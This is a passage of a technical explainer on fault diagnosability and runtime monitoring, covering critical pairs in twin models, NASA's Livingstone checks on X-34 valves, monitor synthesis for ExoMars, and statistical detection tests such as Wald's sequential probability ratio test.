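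*Diagnosability of Patterns and Single-Faults*, a guide to the tool Twina from the French research laboratory LAAS, shows how much work a search can save by stopping at the first critical pair. For one undiagnosable benchmark, the full coupled model had 55,402 groups of states and took about three seconds to build and check. A search that built the model as it went found a critical pair after 293 groups, in 0.003 seconds. The saving may disappear for a diagnosable system, because the search then has to cover the whole model.

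Once the solver returns a critical pair, the engineer has to decide whether both runs could really happen. If one of them is impossible, the model allows behaviour that the real system can't produce, or it lacks an assumption about how people use the system. If both are possible, the monitor needs another signal that differs between them.

Critical pairs also help narrow down which signals to monitor. Bittner describes a method that starts with no sensors and looks for a critical pair. Any adequate set of sensors must include at least one that would distinguish the two runs in that pair, so the method discards every set that does not. It then tries the cheapest remaining set and repeats until the solver finds no critical pair.

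### Assumed operating conditions

If a check for a stuck-closed valve includes runs in which nobody tries to open the valve, it will always find a critical pair. Engineers therefore often limit the check to a *context*, a set of assumed operating conditions.

Cimatti and colleagues define a context as having two parts. The first describes the information the monitor has at the start, such as the valve positions. The second specifies which pairs of runs to compare. For example, an engineer might consider only runs in which the controller has opened and closed the solenoid valve at least once, or allow at most one failure in each run. The model checker receives these conditions as part of the formula.

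A narrower context can remove critical pairs but never add any, so stricter assumptions can turn a negative result into a positive one without any change to the system or its sensors. The positive result covers only runs that satisfy those assumptions.

For example, the program that warns the retailer about an overdue index can itself fail. If it fails together with the rebuild job, stale results arrive without a warning, and the loop between (3,0) and (4,1) returns. A context that allows only one fault at a time excludes this case, so the check reports that a monitor can detect the stale index. That assumption is sensible if the two programs run independently, but if they share a server, one crash could stop both, and the guarantee would not apply.

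Cimatti and colleagues found that engineers seldom know the right context in advance. Engineers usually start with the requirements for the diagnosis system and refine the context as the model checker returns critical pairs. Each refinement needs a reason from outside the model, because an engineer who excludes every inconvenient pair will always reach a positive result.

Assuming that something will happen "eventually" can also make the search misleading. Suppose a healthy agent always sends a heartbeat, a short message confirming that it is running, but has no deadline for sending it, while a faulty agent never sends one. Every healthy run eventually differs from the silent faulty run, so the search finds no pair of healthy and faulty runs that look the same forever. But the monitor can never conclude that a silent agent is faulty, because the agent might still send the heartbeat.

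Bittner shows that if a model has no endless critical pair, its faults will eventually be detected, provided that the model has finitely many states and the context rules out a run only because of something that has already happened in it. "A heartbeat at least once a minute" is such a context, because a minute of silence violates it, but "a heartbeat at some point" is not, because the heartbeat could still come after any length of silence.

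### Faults that come and go

In the theorem, a fault either has or has not occurred. But some faults are temporary, and if a designer wants an alarm for each occurrence, comparing two runs at a time is not always enough.

Suppose a system can have brief glitches, and the designer wants an alarm either during each glitch or one step later, and at no other time. Three runs of the system produce the same observations:

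| Run | Steps with a glitch |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 and 5 |
| B | 2 and 5 |
| C | 1 and 4 |

The glitch at step 3 of run A requires an alarm at step 3 or step 4. An alarm at step 3 would be false in run C, which has no glitch at step 2 or 3. An alarm at step 4 would be false in run B, which has no glitch at step 3 or 4. The monitor must behave the same way in all three runs, so it cannot meet the requirement.

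A check that compares two runs at a time misses this problem. In any two runs it compares, each glitch in one is at most one step away from a glitch in the other, so the check finds no critical pair.

Bittner identified this gap and proved that if there is no critical pair for a delay of *d* steps, a monitor can always meet the requirement with a delay of 2*d*. In the example, alarms at steps 2 and 5 would be correct in all three runs if the designer allowed a delay of two steps. The gap does not arise for permanent faults, or if the designer only wants to know whether a glitch has occurred so far.

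### Systems that stop or fall silent

The early methods assume that a system never stops and never runs forever without producing an observation. An AI agent can break the first assumption by crashing and the second by getting stuck in an internal loop. Zhang (2021) explains why the methods depend on these assumptions and how to do without them, in *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems*.

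Suppose the fault in the search agent causes an endless internal loop instead of breaking the connection. In state 2 the agent now repeats a hidden step *u*:

2 –u→ 2

The monitor observes a call and then nothing. It has no clock, so it cannot distinguish this from a healthy agent whose result has not arrived yet. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' twin plant combines only observable steps. At (2,1), there would be no observation that both copies could produce next, just as at (4,1) in the broken-connection example, so the method would wrongly classify the fault as diagnosable.

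Yoo and Lafortune's method includes hidden steps but, as Zhang points out, doesn't record which copy takes them. This can lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose the fault makes the agent stop in state 2, while a healthy agent in state 1 can keep running an internal check that the monitor can't see. The pair (2,1) then has a loop in which only the healthy copy moves. This loop doesn't count against diagnosability, because the definition covers only faulty runs that continue, and the faulty run here has ended. A method that ignores which copy moved could still treat the loop as a critical pair.

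Cassez and Tripakis removed the two assumptions in 2008 by tracking which copy takes each hidden step. Zhang uses a simpler version called *concurrent composition*. The copies take observable steps together if their observations match, and one copy waits while the other takes a hidden step. Only a loop in which the faulty copy moves counts as evidence. The five-step search described earlier follows these rules.

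When the agent is stuck in its internal loop, the faulty copy repeats *u* at (2,1) while the healthy copy waits. The search finds this loop and correctly reports that the fault is not diagnosable. If the fault instead makes the agent stop and only the healthy copy can move, the search ignores the resulting loop.

Zhang uses the same construction to test whether a monitor could *predict* a fault. Both copies are now healthy, and Zhang looks for a pair in which one could fail at the next step while the other could continue forever without failing. The search agent has such a pair at (1,1), so no monitor could predict that its connection was about to break.

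Concurrent composition correctly tests for diagnosability as defined, but the result may not be useful for a system that stops. The definition covers only runs that continue for long enough after a fault, so if the agent crashes in state 2 and produces no more events, the monitor is not required to detect the crash. The search can therefore report that the fault is diagnosable even though the monitor never detects it.

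Engineers can avoid this by adding a hidden step from each stopped state back to itself, so that a crashed run counts as continuing forever. The search will then find a loop at (2,1), which shows that the monitor cannot detect the crash. Engineers could make the crash detectable by giving the monitor a clock and requiring the tool to return each result within a fixed time.

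## What did these checks find when applied to aerospace systems?

In May 1999, NASA's Deep Space One became the first operational spacecraft controlled by AI software. The software, Remote Agent, had one program to make plans, another to carry them out, and a third, Livingstone, to diagnose faults. Pecheur's *Verification of Intelligent Control Software* describes how researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center later checked Livingstone's models of other equipment, including a rocket propulsion system.

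In this work the AI monitored the propulsion system, so the researchers needed a model of valves, tanks and sensors rather than of an AI system.

### How Livingstone finds a fault

Engineers give Livingstone a model that lists the healthy and faulty modes of every component. A valve, for example, may be working normally, stuck open or stuck closed. The model divides continuous quantities like pressure into a few ranges, such as low, nominal and high, and allows any component to fail at any time.

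Livingstone tracks the commands sent to the hardware and uses the model to predict the result. If the sensor readings contradict the prediction, Livingstone searches for the most likely combination of component modes that would explain the readings. It can then suggest a way to recover.

A monitor that uses belief sets raises an alarm only when a fault is certain. Livingstone reports the most likely explanation, so it can answer when the evidence is ambiguous, but the answer may be wrong. A diagnosability check shows engineers where such ambiguity can arise. Cimatti and colleagues' version of the check ignores likelihoods and tests only whether an ideal monitor could tell two conditions apart.

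A Livingstone model is compact, has finitely many states and marks which modes are faulty, so a solver can search it. Engineers had usually translated their designs for model checkers by hand, which took weeks or months. Pecheur and Reid Simmons of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that translates Livingstone models automatically, and a later version can also produce the two copies needed for a coupled twin model.

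### Two ways to represent the coupled model

*Practical Formal Verification of Diagnosability of Large Models via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cavada and Pecheur, 2003) tested whether the method was practical for three large Livingstone models. RWGS describes a plant for making spacecraft propellant from the Martian atmosphere. X-34 describes the main propulsion system of a reusable launch vehicle, and PITEX is a larger, more complex version of X-34. X-34 and PITEX each contain about a thousand constraints.

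Many model checkers at the time used *binary decision diagrams*, which represent sets of states as a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the model's variables. The questions always come in the same order, and a bad order can make the diagram enormous. For a single copy of RWGS, the model checker NuSMV took 1,016 seconds to build the diagrams without a good order and 14 seconds with one, but finding that order took more than 900 seconds.

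NuSMV can also write the model as a logical formula for a SAT solver. The table compares the two approaches on the coupled models. It also includes Bwolen Yang's version of the model checker SMV, a second program that uses decision diagrams, which automatically removes redundant variables.

| Coupled model | Decision diagrams, Yang's SMV | Decision diagrams, NuSMV | SAT formula, NuSMV |
|---|---|---|---|
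| RWGS | out of memory | out of time | 1 second, 26 MB |
| X-34 | out of memory | out of memory | 1 second, 17 MB |
| PITEX | not tried | not tried | 2 seconds, 28 MB |

The limits were 1.5 gigabytes of memory and 24 hours. Yang's program could build single copies within these limits, though, taking 10 seconds for X-34 and 241 seconds for PITEX.

The SAT times in the table cover only writing the formula, but solving it was also fast. In Cimatti and colleagues' experiments, NuSMV took less than two seconds on every question about coupled models with about 600 variables. They attribute this speed to Livingstone models having a huge number of states but little depth. The latest model of the propellant plant has around 10⁵⁵ states, all reachable within three steps, so even short runs cover much of its behaviour. Cavada and Pecheur caution that SAT solvers might do less well on other kinds of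 model.

NuSMV proved by induction that no critical pair exists. It showed that the two copies could not start in a critical pair of states, and that no step could take them from a non-critical pair to a critical one. This rules out critical pairs in runs of any length, so the solver doesn't have to check progressively longer runs.

### Checking the X-34's valves

Cavada and Pecheur took their questions from tests that engineers had already used on Livingstone. In the tests they chose, a valve became stuck, and Livingstone passed if it reported the right fault. Each test covered a single run, but the new check covered every run the model allowed in a given context.

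The researchers first ran the checks without any context. Every check failed, and each time NuSMV found a critical pair only two steps long. They had expected this, because the pairs involved several components failing at once, far outside the intended operating conditions. They then limited the number of failures and looked more closely at three valves.

One check tested whether a monitor could tell that a valve called PV03 was stuck closed rather than open. It allowed any number of failures in the faulty copy and none in the healthy one. NuSMV proved that a monitor could always tell the difference.

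Another valve, SV31, could stick open when it should have been closed. A monitor could detect this fault if it was the only failure in the faulty copy. When the researchers allowed two failures, NuSMV found a critical pair in which a microswitch had also broken and gave the reading for a closed valve. The researchers considered this combination very unlikely. When they required the microswitch to work, the check succeeded again, so they concluded that nothing else could hide the fault.

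The result they considered most relevant concerned VR01, a valve that releases excess pressure from the liquid oxygen tank. If VR01 stuck open and nobody noticed, the vehicle could lose all its stored oxygen. NuSMV found a critical pair even with one failure in the faulty copy and none in the healthy one. VR01 was stuck open in one run and closed in the other, and the monitor received the same observations from both.

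The researchers spent a couple of hours going through this result with one of the experts who had built the model. The output was hard to read because it listed the variables of the two runs separately, without showing where they differed. The oxygen tank turned out not to be pressurised in either run, so the rates of pressure change had fallen below thresholds in a way the model's builders had not anticipated. Real rates could not suddenly reach those values, so the model lacked a constraint. The expert added that the situation was not relevant to real operation. When the researchers required the valves that pressurise the tank to be open, the critical pair disappeared.

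The study found a mistake in the model but no real fault that the X-34's sensors would miss. Cimatti and colleagues, who appear to describe the same discovery, consider it significant because engineers had repeatedly tested the model. Such a mistake also affects the monitor, Livingstone, which uses the same model to interpret sensor readings. If the model makes a stuck valve look like a healthy one, Livingstone may report the valve as healthy because that is the more likely explanation.

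Even if a system is diagnosable, its monitor may have errors. To test Livingstone, Pecheur and Tony Lindsey developed Livingstone PathFinder, which runs the real diagnosis program against a simulator. It tries every combination of commands and faults in a script and compares Livingstone's diagnoses with the simulated faults. They used it on the PITEX model, which has 535 components. This method can expose errors in Livingstone's search that a coupled twin model would not show, but it covers only the scripted situations. By default, the simulator uses the same model as Livingstone, so a mistake in the model would affect both and might go unnoticed.

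### From alarm requirements to a finished monitor

*Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (Bozzano, 2017) reviews later work at Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, Italy. While Livingstone searches for an explanation as the hardware runs, the Trento group computes the monitor's responses in advance and stores them as a state machine. Bozzano and his co-authors argue that engineers need an explicit model of the monitor, such as a state machine, to verify formally that it works as part of a spacecraft's fault management.

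The process starts with a language for alarm requirements. The designer specifies the condition to detect, the permitted delay, and whether the monitor must catch the condition in every run or only in runs where it can be detected. The designer also chooses whether the monitor must be maximal, which means it raises each alarm as early as possible. Each combination of choices corresponds to a formula that a model checker can use.

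Bozzano and colleagues illustrate these choices with a system of two batteries and two sensors. Normally each battery powers one sensor. No monitor could meet a requirement to detect every leaking battery, because a healthy battery can also lose charge while it is in use. But if the system switches both sensors to Battery 2 while Battery 1 is charged, nothing draws power from Battery 1, so any fall in its charge must come from a leak. A monitor that stores the earlier charge can detect leaks in runs like this.

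Designers can check their requirements before they build anything. For example, an alarm that depends on two faults will never go off in a model that allows only one fault at a time.

A program then builds the monitor as a diagnoser, with one state for each belief set the observations can produce. Bozzano and colleagues prove that this monitor is maximal and never raises a false alarm on a run the model allows, so it is correct by construction.

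The aerospace company Thales Alenia Space tried the method on a model of the ExoMars Trace Gas Orbiter, in a project funded by the European Space Agency. The model had 11 components, 10 faults and 90 bits of variables, which allow about 10²⁷ combinations. The monitor had only 754 states, avoiding the exponential growth that can make diagnosers unmanageable. A model checker confirmed that the monitor was correct.

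Most of the modelled faults were not diagnosable in every run. The engineers could build the monitor only because the language let them limit the requirements to runs that reveal the fault. The alarms also had no deadline, so some could come long after the fault.

A second project took account of how long faults take to spread through the orbiter. It covered three faults in each of two redundant inertial units, which could make the spacecraft lose control of its orientation. The monitor had 2,413 states, more than three times as many as the first, probably because it had to keep track of time. The European Space Agency and the industrial partner evaluated both projects positively, but the trials used models and did not show how the monitors would perform in flight.

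### Choosing the cheapest sensors

When a check finds a critical pair, the designer may have to add a sensor, which costs money and adds weight. *Symbolic Synthesis of Observability Requirements for Diagnosability* (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2012) describes software that finds sets of sensors sufficient for diagnosability. It can rank these sets by cost, by whether they contain unnecessary sensors, and by detection delay.

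Bittner later tested several such methods on 1,504 problems, including some based on the X-34 and on the Cassini space probe. The method that uses critical pairs to rule out inadequate sets found the cheapest sufficient sets in 1,421 cases. When all sensors had the same cost, it solved only 1,181, because it could no longer use cost to choose which set to try next. The costs in the main test were random numbers from 1 to 8, so the results show how well the method handles large models rather than how much money it would save on a real spacecraft.

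The number of sensors needed varied widely. For one Cassini model, one signal was enough to detect a leak in the helium tank. For an electronic circuit with up to 196 signals to choose from, only one set worked, and it contained 15 signals.

Checking a given set of sensors is easier than finding the cheapest set. Bittner ran 589 checks on systems known to be diagnosable, with a limit of 15 minutes each. The model checker proved diagnosability in all but 22 checks, all of which involved one large model of a planetary rover.

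Checks with strict timing requirements generally took longer, and some of those requirements were impossible to meet. In one Cassini model, a monitor could detect the helium leak within 19 steps, but no monitor could reliably raise the alarm exactly 19 steps after the leak began, or after any other fixed delay that Bittner tried. A monitor could detect that a leak had occurred without being able to determine exactly when it had started.

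The cheapest sufficient set contains no spare sensors, so if one breaks, as the microswitch did in the SV31 check, the monitor may no longer be able to detect the fault. Designers can guard against this by including sensor failures in the model before they choose the set, though that set may cost more.

### Does the model match the hardware?

Cimatti and colleagues explicitly do not address whether a model matches the real system. Proofs about monitors that are correct by construction, and about sufficient sets of sensors, depend on the model matching the system.

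In the VR01 check, the model allowed behaviour that the real system could not produce. An expert spotted the mistake when this behaviour appeared in a critical pair and recognised it as impossible. Extra behaviour can make a diagnosable system look undiagnosable, but it can't make an undiagnosable system pass a check for a fixed delay, because adding runs to a model never removes a critical pair.

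A model that leaves out something the real system can do is more dangerous. In Cimatti and colleagues' example, the main valve can only be working, stuck open or stuck closed. Suppose a real valve stuck halfway and the sensors gave the same readings as for a healthy valve. The model contains no such run, so the solver would not find this critical pair. It would report that a monitor can detect every valve fault, and an expert would have no counterexample to question. Dividing pressure into broad ranges can cause a similar problem if a slow leak changes the pressure in a way that the model does not represent.

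To find such omissions, engineers need evidence from outside the model, such as tests of real valves or measurements of the hardware in operation.

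## What can be guaranteed when behaviour is random?

The diagnosability checks on spacecraft valves and tanks depend only on what can happen after a fault, not on how often it happens. But for some faults, frequency is the only evidence. Suppose the search tool behind the retailer's agent times out with probability 0.1 on each search when it is healthy, and 0.2 when a disk is failing. Searches are independent, and the monitor's only input is a log of which ones timed out.

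A healthy or a faulty search tool can produce any log of finite length. For example, a healthy tool could time out 50 times in a row, and a faulty one could answer 1,000 searches without a timeout. Every faulty run therefore has a healthy run with the same observations, so the fault is not diagnosable in the strict sense, however long a delay the designer allows. But after 10,000 searches, a healthy tool will have timed out about 1,000 times and a faulty one about 2,000 times, so the two logs are easy to tell apart. The strict definition gives very unlikely runs the same weight as common ones. For a random system, it makes more sense to ask how small the probability of a wrong verdict can be.

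### Measuring how different two systems look

*Total variation distance* measures how well a monitor could tell two random systems apart. Take any event that the log can show, such as "at least 15 timeouts in the first 100 searches", and calculate its probability in each system. The distance is the largest difference that any event gives:

d = max over all events E of |P_faulty(E) − P_healthy(E)|

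The distance is 0 if each log has the same probability in both systems. It is 1 if some event has probability 1 in one system and probability 0 in the other.

A monitor can use any event E as its rule for raising an alarm. P_faulty(E) is then the probability of catching the fault, and P_healthy(E) is the probability of a false alarm. The table shows the rule with the largest difference between these two probabilities for each of three log lengths.

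| Searches in the log | Raise an alarm after | Faults caught | False alarms | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 timeout | 20% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10 | at least 2 timeouts | 62% | 26% | 0.36 |
| 100 | at least 15 timeouts | 92% | 7% | 0.85 |

If the log has no length limit, the distance is 1, because the share of timeouts settles at 20% with probability 1 for the faulty tool and probability 0 for the healthy one.

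### When watching for longer is enough

Most systems are more complicated than a series of independent searches. For example, timeouts may come in bursts because the network is less reliable at some hours than at others. A *hidden Markov model* can represent such bursts. It moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities and produces observations along the way. The observer sees only the observations, not the states.

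In *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, Kiefer and Sistla (2016) studied when a monitor can identify which of two hidden Markov chains produced a single run. They call the chains *distinguishable* if, for every error level ε > 0, some monitor is correct with probability at least 1 − ε whichever chain is running. They proved that two chains are distinguishable exactly when the total variation distance between them is 1.

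Suppose a monitor reports a fault with probability at least 1 − ε on the faulty model and at most ε on the healthy one. These probabilities differ by at least 1 − 2ε, so the distance between the models is at least 1 − 2ε. If such a monitor exists for every ε > 0, the distance must be 1. Conversely, if the distance is 1, some event has probability 1 on the faulty model and 0 on the healthy one. A monitor may need an endless log to determine whether that event has occurred, but a long enough finite log gives an answer as reliable as the designer wants.

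If the distance is below 1, watching a single run for longer does not help. For example, a tool might run a self-test when it starts, which prints a warning with probability 0.6 if the tool is faulty and 0.4 if it is healthy. If both behave identically from then on, the distance is 0.2 after one step and remains so after a million. The operator could get more evidence by restarting the tool many times and counting the warnings, because a monitor with access to several independent runs can separate any two models that differ at all.

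Even at distance 1, a monitor may need to use the order of outputs, not just their counts. Darwin and Kiefer (2022), in *On the Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Hidden Markov Models*, describe a machine with two hidden states. In state 1 it prints *a* with probability 1/3 and stays there, or prints *b* and moves to state 2. In state 2 it prints *a* with probability 2/3 and stays there, or prints *b* and moves back to state 1. Suppose the monitor must work out which state the machine started in. The long-run share of *a*s is 5/9 from either start, so the monitor can't use it to tell them apart. It can use the order of the letters, because each *b* switches the state. For each possible starting state, the monitor can follow the switches and check whether *a*s are more common when the machine should be in state 2.

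Kiefer and Sistla's test for distinguishability runs in polynomial time. Their result corrected an earlier paper, co-written by Sistla, that wrongly claimed no algorithm could decide a closely related question about monitors. A positive test shows that suitable monitors exist but does not provide one, so Kiefer and Sistla also constructed some. The number of observations these monitors need grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

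### Two weaker kinds of diagnosability

*Diagnosability of stochastic discrete-event systems* (Thorsley and Teneketzis, 2005) adapted the definition of diagnosability to random systems by proposing two weaker versions, *A-diagnosability* and *AA-diagnosability*.

A-diagnosability still requires that the monitor raise an alarm only when its observations prove a fault has occurred, but the delay can be random. The probability that the observations are still inconclusive *n* steps after a fault must approach zero as *n* grows. For example, suppose a machine's light can turn red only after a fault, and then does so with probability 1/2 at each step. The delay has no fixed limit, but the chance that the light has never been red halves with each step after the fault, reaching 1 in 1,024 after ten steps, so the machine is A-diagnosable.

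*Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* (2017) states the requirement that, after any fault, the run must always have some possible continuation that would reveal the fault. This requirement doesn't depend on the exact probabilities.

When behaviour is random, a monitor can guarantee certainty about faults without guaranteeing certainty about health, although the two guarantees are equivalent for a single observer with a fixed deadline. In the machine with the red light, the monitor will almost surely confirm a fault eventually, but no stretch of green light, however long, can confirm that the machine is healthy. *Foundation of Diagnosis and Predictability in Probabilistic Systems* (Bertrand, Haddad and Lefaucheux, 2014) uses a similar system to show that designers must say whether they want certainty about faulty runs only or about healthy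 runs too.

AA-diagnosability permits false alarms, provided that the designer can make their probability as small as desired. The search tool is AA-diagnosable but not A-diagnosable, because no log ever proves that the disk is failing. Haddad (2026), in *Semantical and Algorithmic Features of Diagnosis and Prediction*, works through a comparable case. A machine is faulty from the start with probability 1/2. It then prints a series of *a*s and *b*s, in which each letter is *b* with probability 3/4 if the machine is faulty and 1/4 if it is healthy. After *A* *a*s and *B* *b*s, the probability that the machine is healthy is

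1 / (1 + 3^(B − A))

Once the *b*s outnumber the *a*s by seven, the chance that the machine is healthy is 1 in 2,188. If the machine is faulty, the *b*s will eventually lead by any margin the designer chooses, so the monitor can wait until it reaches the required level of confidence. According to *Failure diagnosis and prognosis in stochastic discrete-event and cyber-physical systems*, a detector can achieve any desired rates of false alarms and missed faults exactly when the system is AA-diagnosable.

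Researchers took more than a decade to establish how hard these properties are to check. *Polynomial Test for Stochastic Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (Chen and Kumar, 2013) gave fast tests for both. A year later, Bertrand and colleagues showed that the test for A-diagnosability was wrong and that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so a fast test probably does not exist. *Revised Test for Stochastic Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (2018) corrected the 2013 algorithms. AA-diagnosability is easier to check. Bertrand's group used the same earlier work on total variation distance as Kiefer and Sistla to prove that it can be decided in polynomial time.

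Diagnosability is easier to check when the monitor is allowed occasional errors. Checking A-diagnosability is hard because, as with opacity, comparing pairs of runs is not enough. A monitor that may occasionally be wrong only needs the faulty explanation to become overwhelmingly more likely than the healthy one, and algorithms can test for this with linear programming. But if the designer asks about one fixed error level, such as 1%, instead of every level, no algorithm can answer the question for all models.

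### A test that can run forever

To decide when to raise the alarm, a monitor for the search tool can use the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test tracks the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the log so far if the tool is faulty divided by the probability of the same log if the tool is healthy.

The ratio starts at 1. Each timeout multiplies it by 0.2/0.1 = 2, and each successful search multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 = 8/9. After 100 searches, the ratio is about 85 if 20 timed out and about 1/39 if only 10 did.

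Wald's test stops when the ratio gets high enough to declare a fault or low enough to declare the system healthy. A monitor that has to keep watching needs only the upper threshold. Its designer chooses a number α, such as 0.001, and the monitor raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α, in this case 1,000. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is then at most α, even if it runs forever.

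Kiefer and Sistla give a short proof using all the logs that end at the monitor's first alarm. Each of these logs is at least 1/α times as likely in a faulty tool as in a healthy one. No run can begin with two of them, because each stops at the first alarm, so their probabilities in a faulty tool add up to at most 1. Their probabilities in a healthy tool therefore add up to at most α, and this sum is the probability of a false alarm.

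By contrast, if the retailer applied an ordinary statistical test to each day's log, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per day, a healthy tool would trigger one about once every three years.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) explains this kind of guarantee in terms of gambling. A gambler starts with $1 and bets all their money on every search. A timeout doubles the money and a successful search leaves 8/9 of it, so the gambler's wealth always equals the likelihood ratio. If the tool is healthy, the expected return on each dollar is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. By *Ville's inequality*, a gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and never goes into debt has a chance of at most α of ever reaching $1/α.

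### How long detection takes

If the tool is faulty, the ratio tends to grow. Its natural logarithm changes on average by

0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(8/9) ≈ 0.139 − 0.094 ≈ 0.044

per search. This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the faulty and healthy tools, a measure of how much evidence each observation adds. To reach a ratio of 1,000, the logarithm must climb to ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. At 0.0444 per search, this takes about 156 searches.

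The last timeout may push the ratio above 1,000 but never above 2,000, so the exact average lies between 156 and 171. Individual runs vary a lot, with a standard deviation of roughly 90 searches. *Diagnosability Degree of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* (Bazille, Fabre and Genest, 2017) therefore studies the whole distribution of the detection delay.

The delay depends heavily on how much the fault changes the timeout rate. The next table gives approximate average delays for α = 0.001, with the monitor tuned to the right rate in each case.

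| Timeout rate after the fault | Divergence per search | Searches until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 | 14 |
| 20% | 0.044 | 156 |
| 15% | 0.012 | 565 |
| 11% | 0.00054 | 12,800 |

For small changes, a fault that raises the rate half as much takes about four times as long to detect. Stricter limits on false alarms add relatively little delay. Cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the delay, from 156 searches to 311.

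Darwin and Kiefer proved that a similar formula holds for hidden Markov models as α becomes small. One of their examples uses a model that other researchers fitted to brain signals from 51 healthy and 51 diseased people, observed every 30 seconds during sleep. The logarithm of the ratio moved by about 0.008 per observation. At that rate, a test with α = 0.001 would need around 860 observations, or just over seven hours of sleep.

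In a hidden Markov model, the speed can also differ from run to run. Darwin and Kiefer describe a system in which half the runs provide steady evidence. In the other half, the ratio becomes 3/2 at the first step and stays there, so the test may never reach a verdict.

### When the assumed rates are wrong

The limit on false alarms holds even if the designer misjudges the fault, because the bet is still fair when the tool is healthy. The mistake affects only detection. Suppose the designer expects a failing disk to raise the timeout rate to 20%, but it rises only to 15%. The monitor then needs about 1,800 searches to detect the fault, three times as many as a monitor tuned to 15%. If the rate is below about 14.5%, the ratio tends to fall and the monitor may never raise an alarm.

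A mistake about healthy behaviour is worse, because it breaks the guarantee. If a healthy tool times out 12% of the time instead of 10%, the expected return on each dollar is about 1.02, so the bet favours the gambler. The chance of ever raising a false alarm goes from at most 0.1% to about 2%. Bursts of timeouts can have a similar effect if the model treats the searches as independent. Kurečka and colleagues reduce this risk by accepting only bets that are fair for a range of healthy behaviour, which also lets them monitor models learned from data.

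### Faults that start at an unknown time

The figure of 156 searches assumes that the disk is failing from the first search. While the tool works properly, evidence that it is healthy accumulates, and the logarithm of the ratio falls by about 0.037 per search. After 1,000 healthy searches the logarithm is near −37, and it has to rise from there to the threshold. If the disk starts failing at that point, detection takes about 980 more searches.

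One remedy is to reset the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This restores an average delay of at most roughly 156 searches, but each reset gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. On average, at least 1,000 searches pass before the first false alarm, because the chance of one before the next reset is at most 1 in 1,000. A healthy tool that runs for long enough will still trigger one.

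Another remedy keeps the lifetime limit on false alarms by dividing the gambler's dollar among all possible starting times. The gambler reserves $1/2 for a fault that starts at the first search, $1/6 for the second, $1/12 for the third and $1/(k(k + 1)) for search *k*. These amounts add up to $1. The gambler doesn't bet a share until its starting time, so all the bets remain fair. If the fault starts at search 1,000, the relevant share is about a millionth of a dollar and must grow a billionfold to reach $1,000, which takes about 467 searches. For a fault that starts at search 1,000,000, it takes about 778. The delay grows very slowly as the system ages.

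The model can also include the probability that the disk fails at each step, if the designer knows it. After each observation, the detector in *Failure diagnosis and prognosis* updates the probability that no fault has occurred, and it raises an alarm when this probability falls below a threshold. It works like a belief set that also records how likely each possible state is. A threshold of 0.001 means that at most one alarm in a thousand is false, whereas α limits the chance that a healthy system ever triggers an alarm. The detector's guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the assumed failure rate.

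Kiefer and Sistla handle unknown starting times by splitting one model into two, one for runs that fail at some point and one for runs that never do. The theorem about total variation distance then applies, and an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a monitor can separate the two groups. But this definition counts a run as faulty from the beginning if it fails at any point, so an alarm raised before the disk fails doesn't count as a false alarm. It also doesn't cover a tool whose disk is bound to fail eventually, because the runs that never fail would then have probability zero. Haddad avoids the first problem by asking whether the fault has already occurred when the monitor raises the alarm.

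### Looking at only some of the steps

Monitoring slows a system down, so operators often switch it off in production. *Selective Monitoring* (Grigore and Kiefer, 2018) studies how many observations a monitor can skip without lowering its chance of reaching a definite verdict.

Suppose an agent handles every refund by looking up the purchase, reading the policy and drafting a reply, in that order. At the fourth step, it either asks a supervisor for approval or issues the refund without asking. A monitor programmed with this order can ignore the first three steps and check only the fourth. Grigore and Kiefer's monitors generalise this approach by skipping observations until one more skip could leave the verdict in doubt.

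This strategy is close to optimal if each observation reveals the system's current state, and an algorithm can work out in polynomial time when to observe. The schedule does not depend on the exact probabilities in the model. Grigore and Kiefer tried the method on 11 popular Java projects, and it cut the number of observations by about half on average.

Hidden states make the problem much harder. No algorithm can decide, for every hidden Markov model, whether a monitor can keep its average number of observations below a given limit without losing verdicts.

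Skipping observations of the search tool does not reduce the number needed to detect a fault, because every search provides the same amount of evidence and no log makes the fault certain. A monitor that checks every second search makes half as many observations per day, but it still needs about 156 of them, which take about 312 searches to collect.

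## Can components of unknown design be made to check one another?

The coupled twin model and the likelihood ratio both require a model of how the system behaves when healthy and when faulty. Engineers have no such model of a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images. But a self-driving car usually has several components that detect pedestrians, and a monitor can compare their outputs without a model of how any of them works.

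### Processors that test one another

In 1967 Preparata, Metze and Chien modelled how a group of computer processors could identify its own faulty members. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone explain this model and adapt it to self-driving cars in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020).

All the processors perform the same computation. Each one compares its result with those of certain others and reports "pass" or "fail" for each. Healthy processors always report correctly, but faulty ones may report anything. A separate program collects the reports and must use their pattern, called the *syndrome*, to work out which processors are faulty.

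The group is *t-diagnosable* if the syndrome always identifies every faulty processor when at most *t* are faulty. This definition assumes a limit on the number of simultaneous faults, whereas diagnosability in a modelled system requires a limit on the delay before a fault becomes certain.

In an example with three processors, A tests B, B tests C and C tests A. The table shows the possible reports if at most one processor is faulty.

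| Faulty processor | A's report on B | B's report on C | C's report on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | pass | pass | pass |
| A | pass or fail | pass | fail |
| B | fail | pass or fail | pass |
| C | pass | fail | pass or fail |

None of the table's seven syndromes appears in two rows, so the group is 1-diagnosable. For example, if C fails A and the other two reports are passes, A must be faulty, because if C were faulty, B would be healthy and would have failed C.

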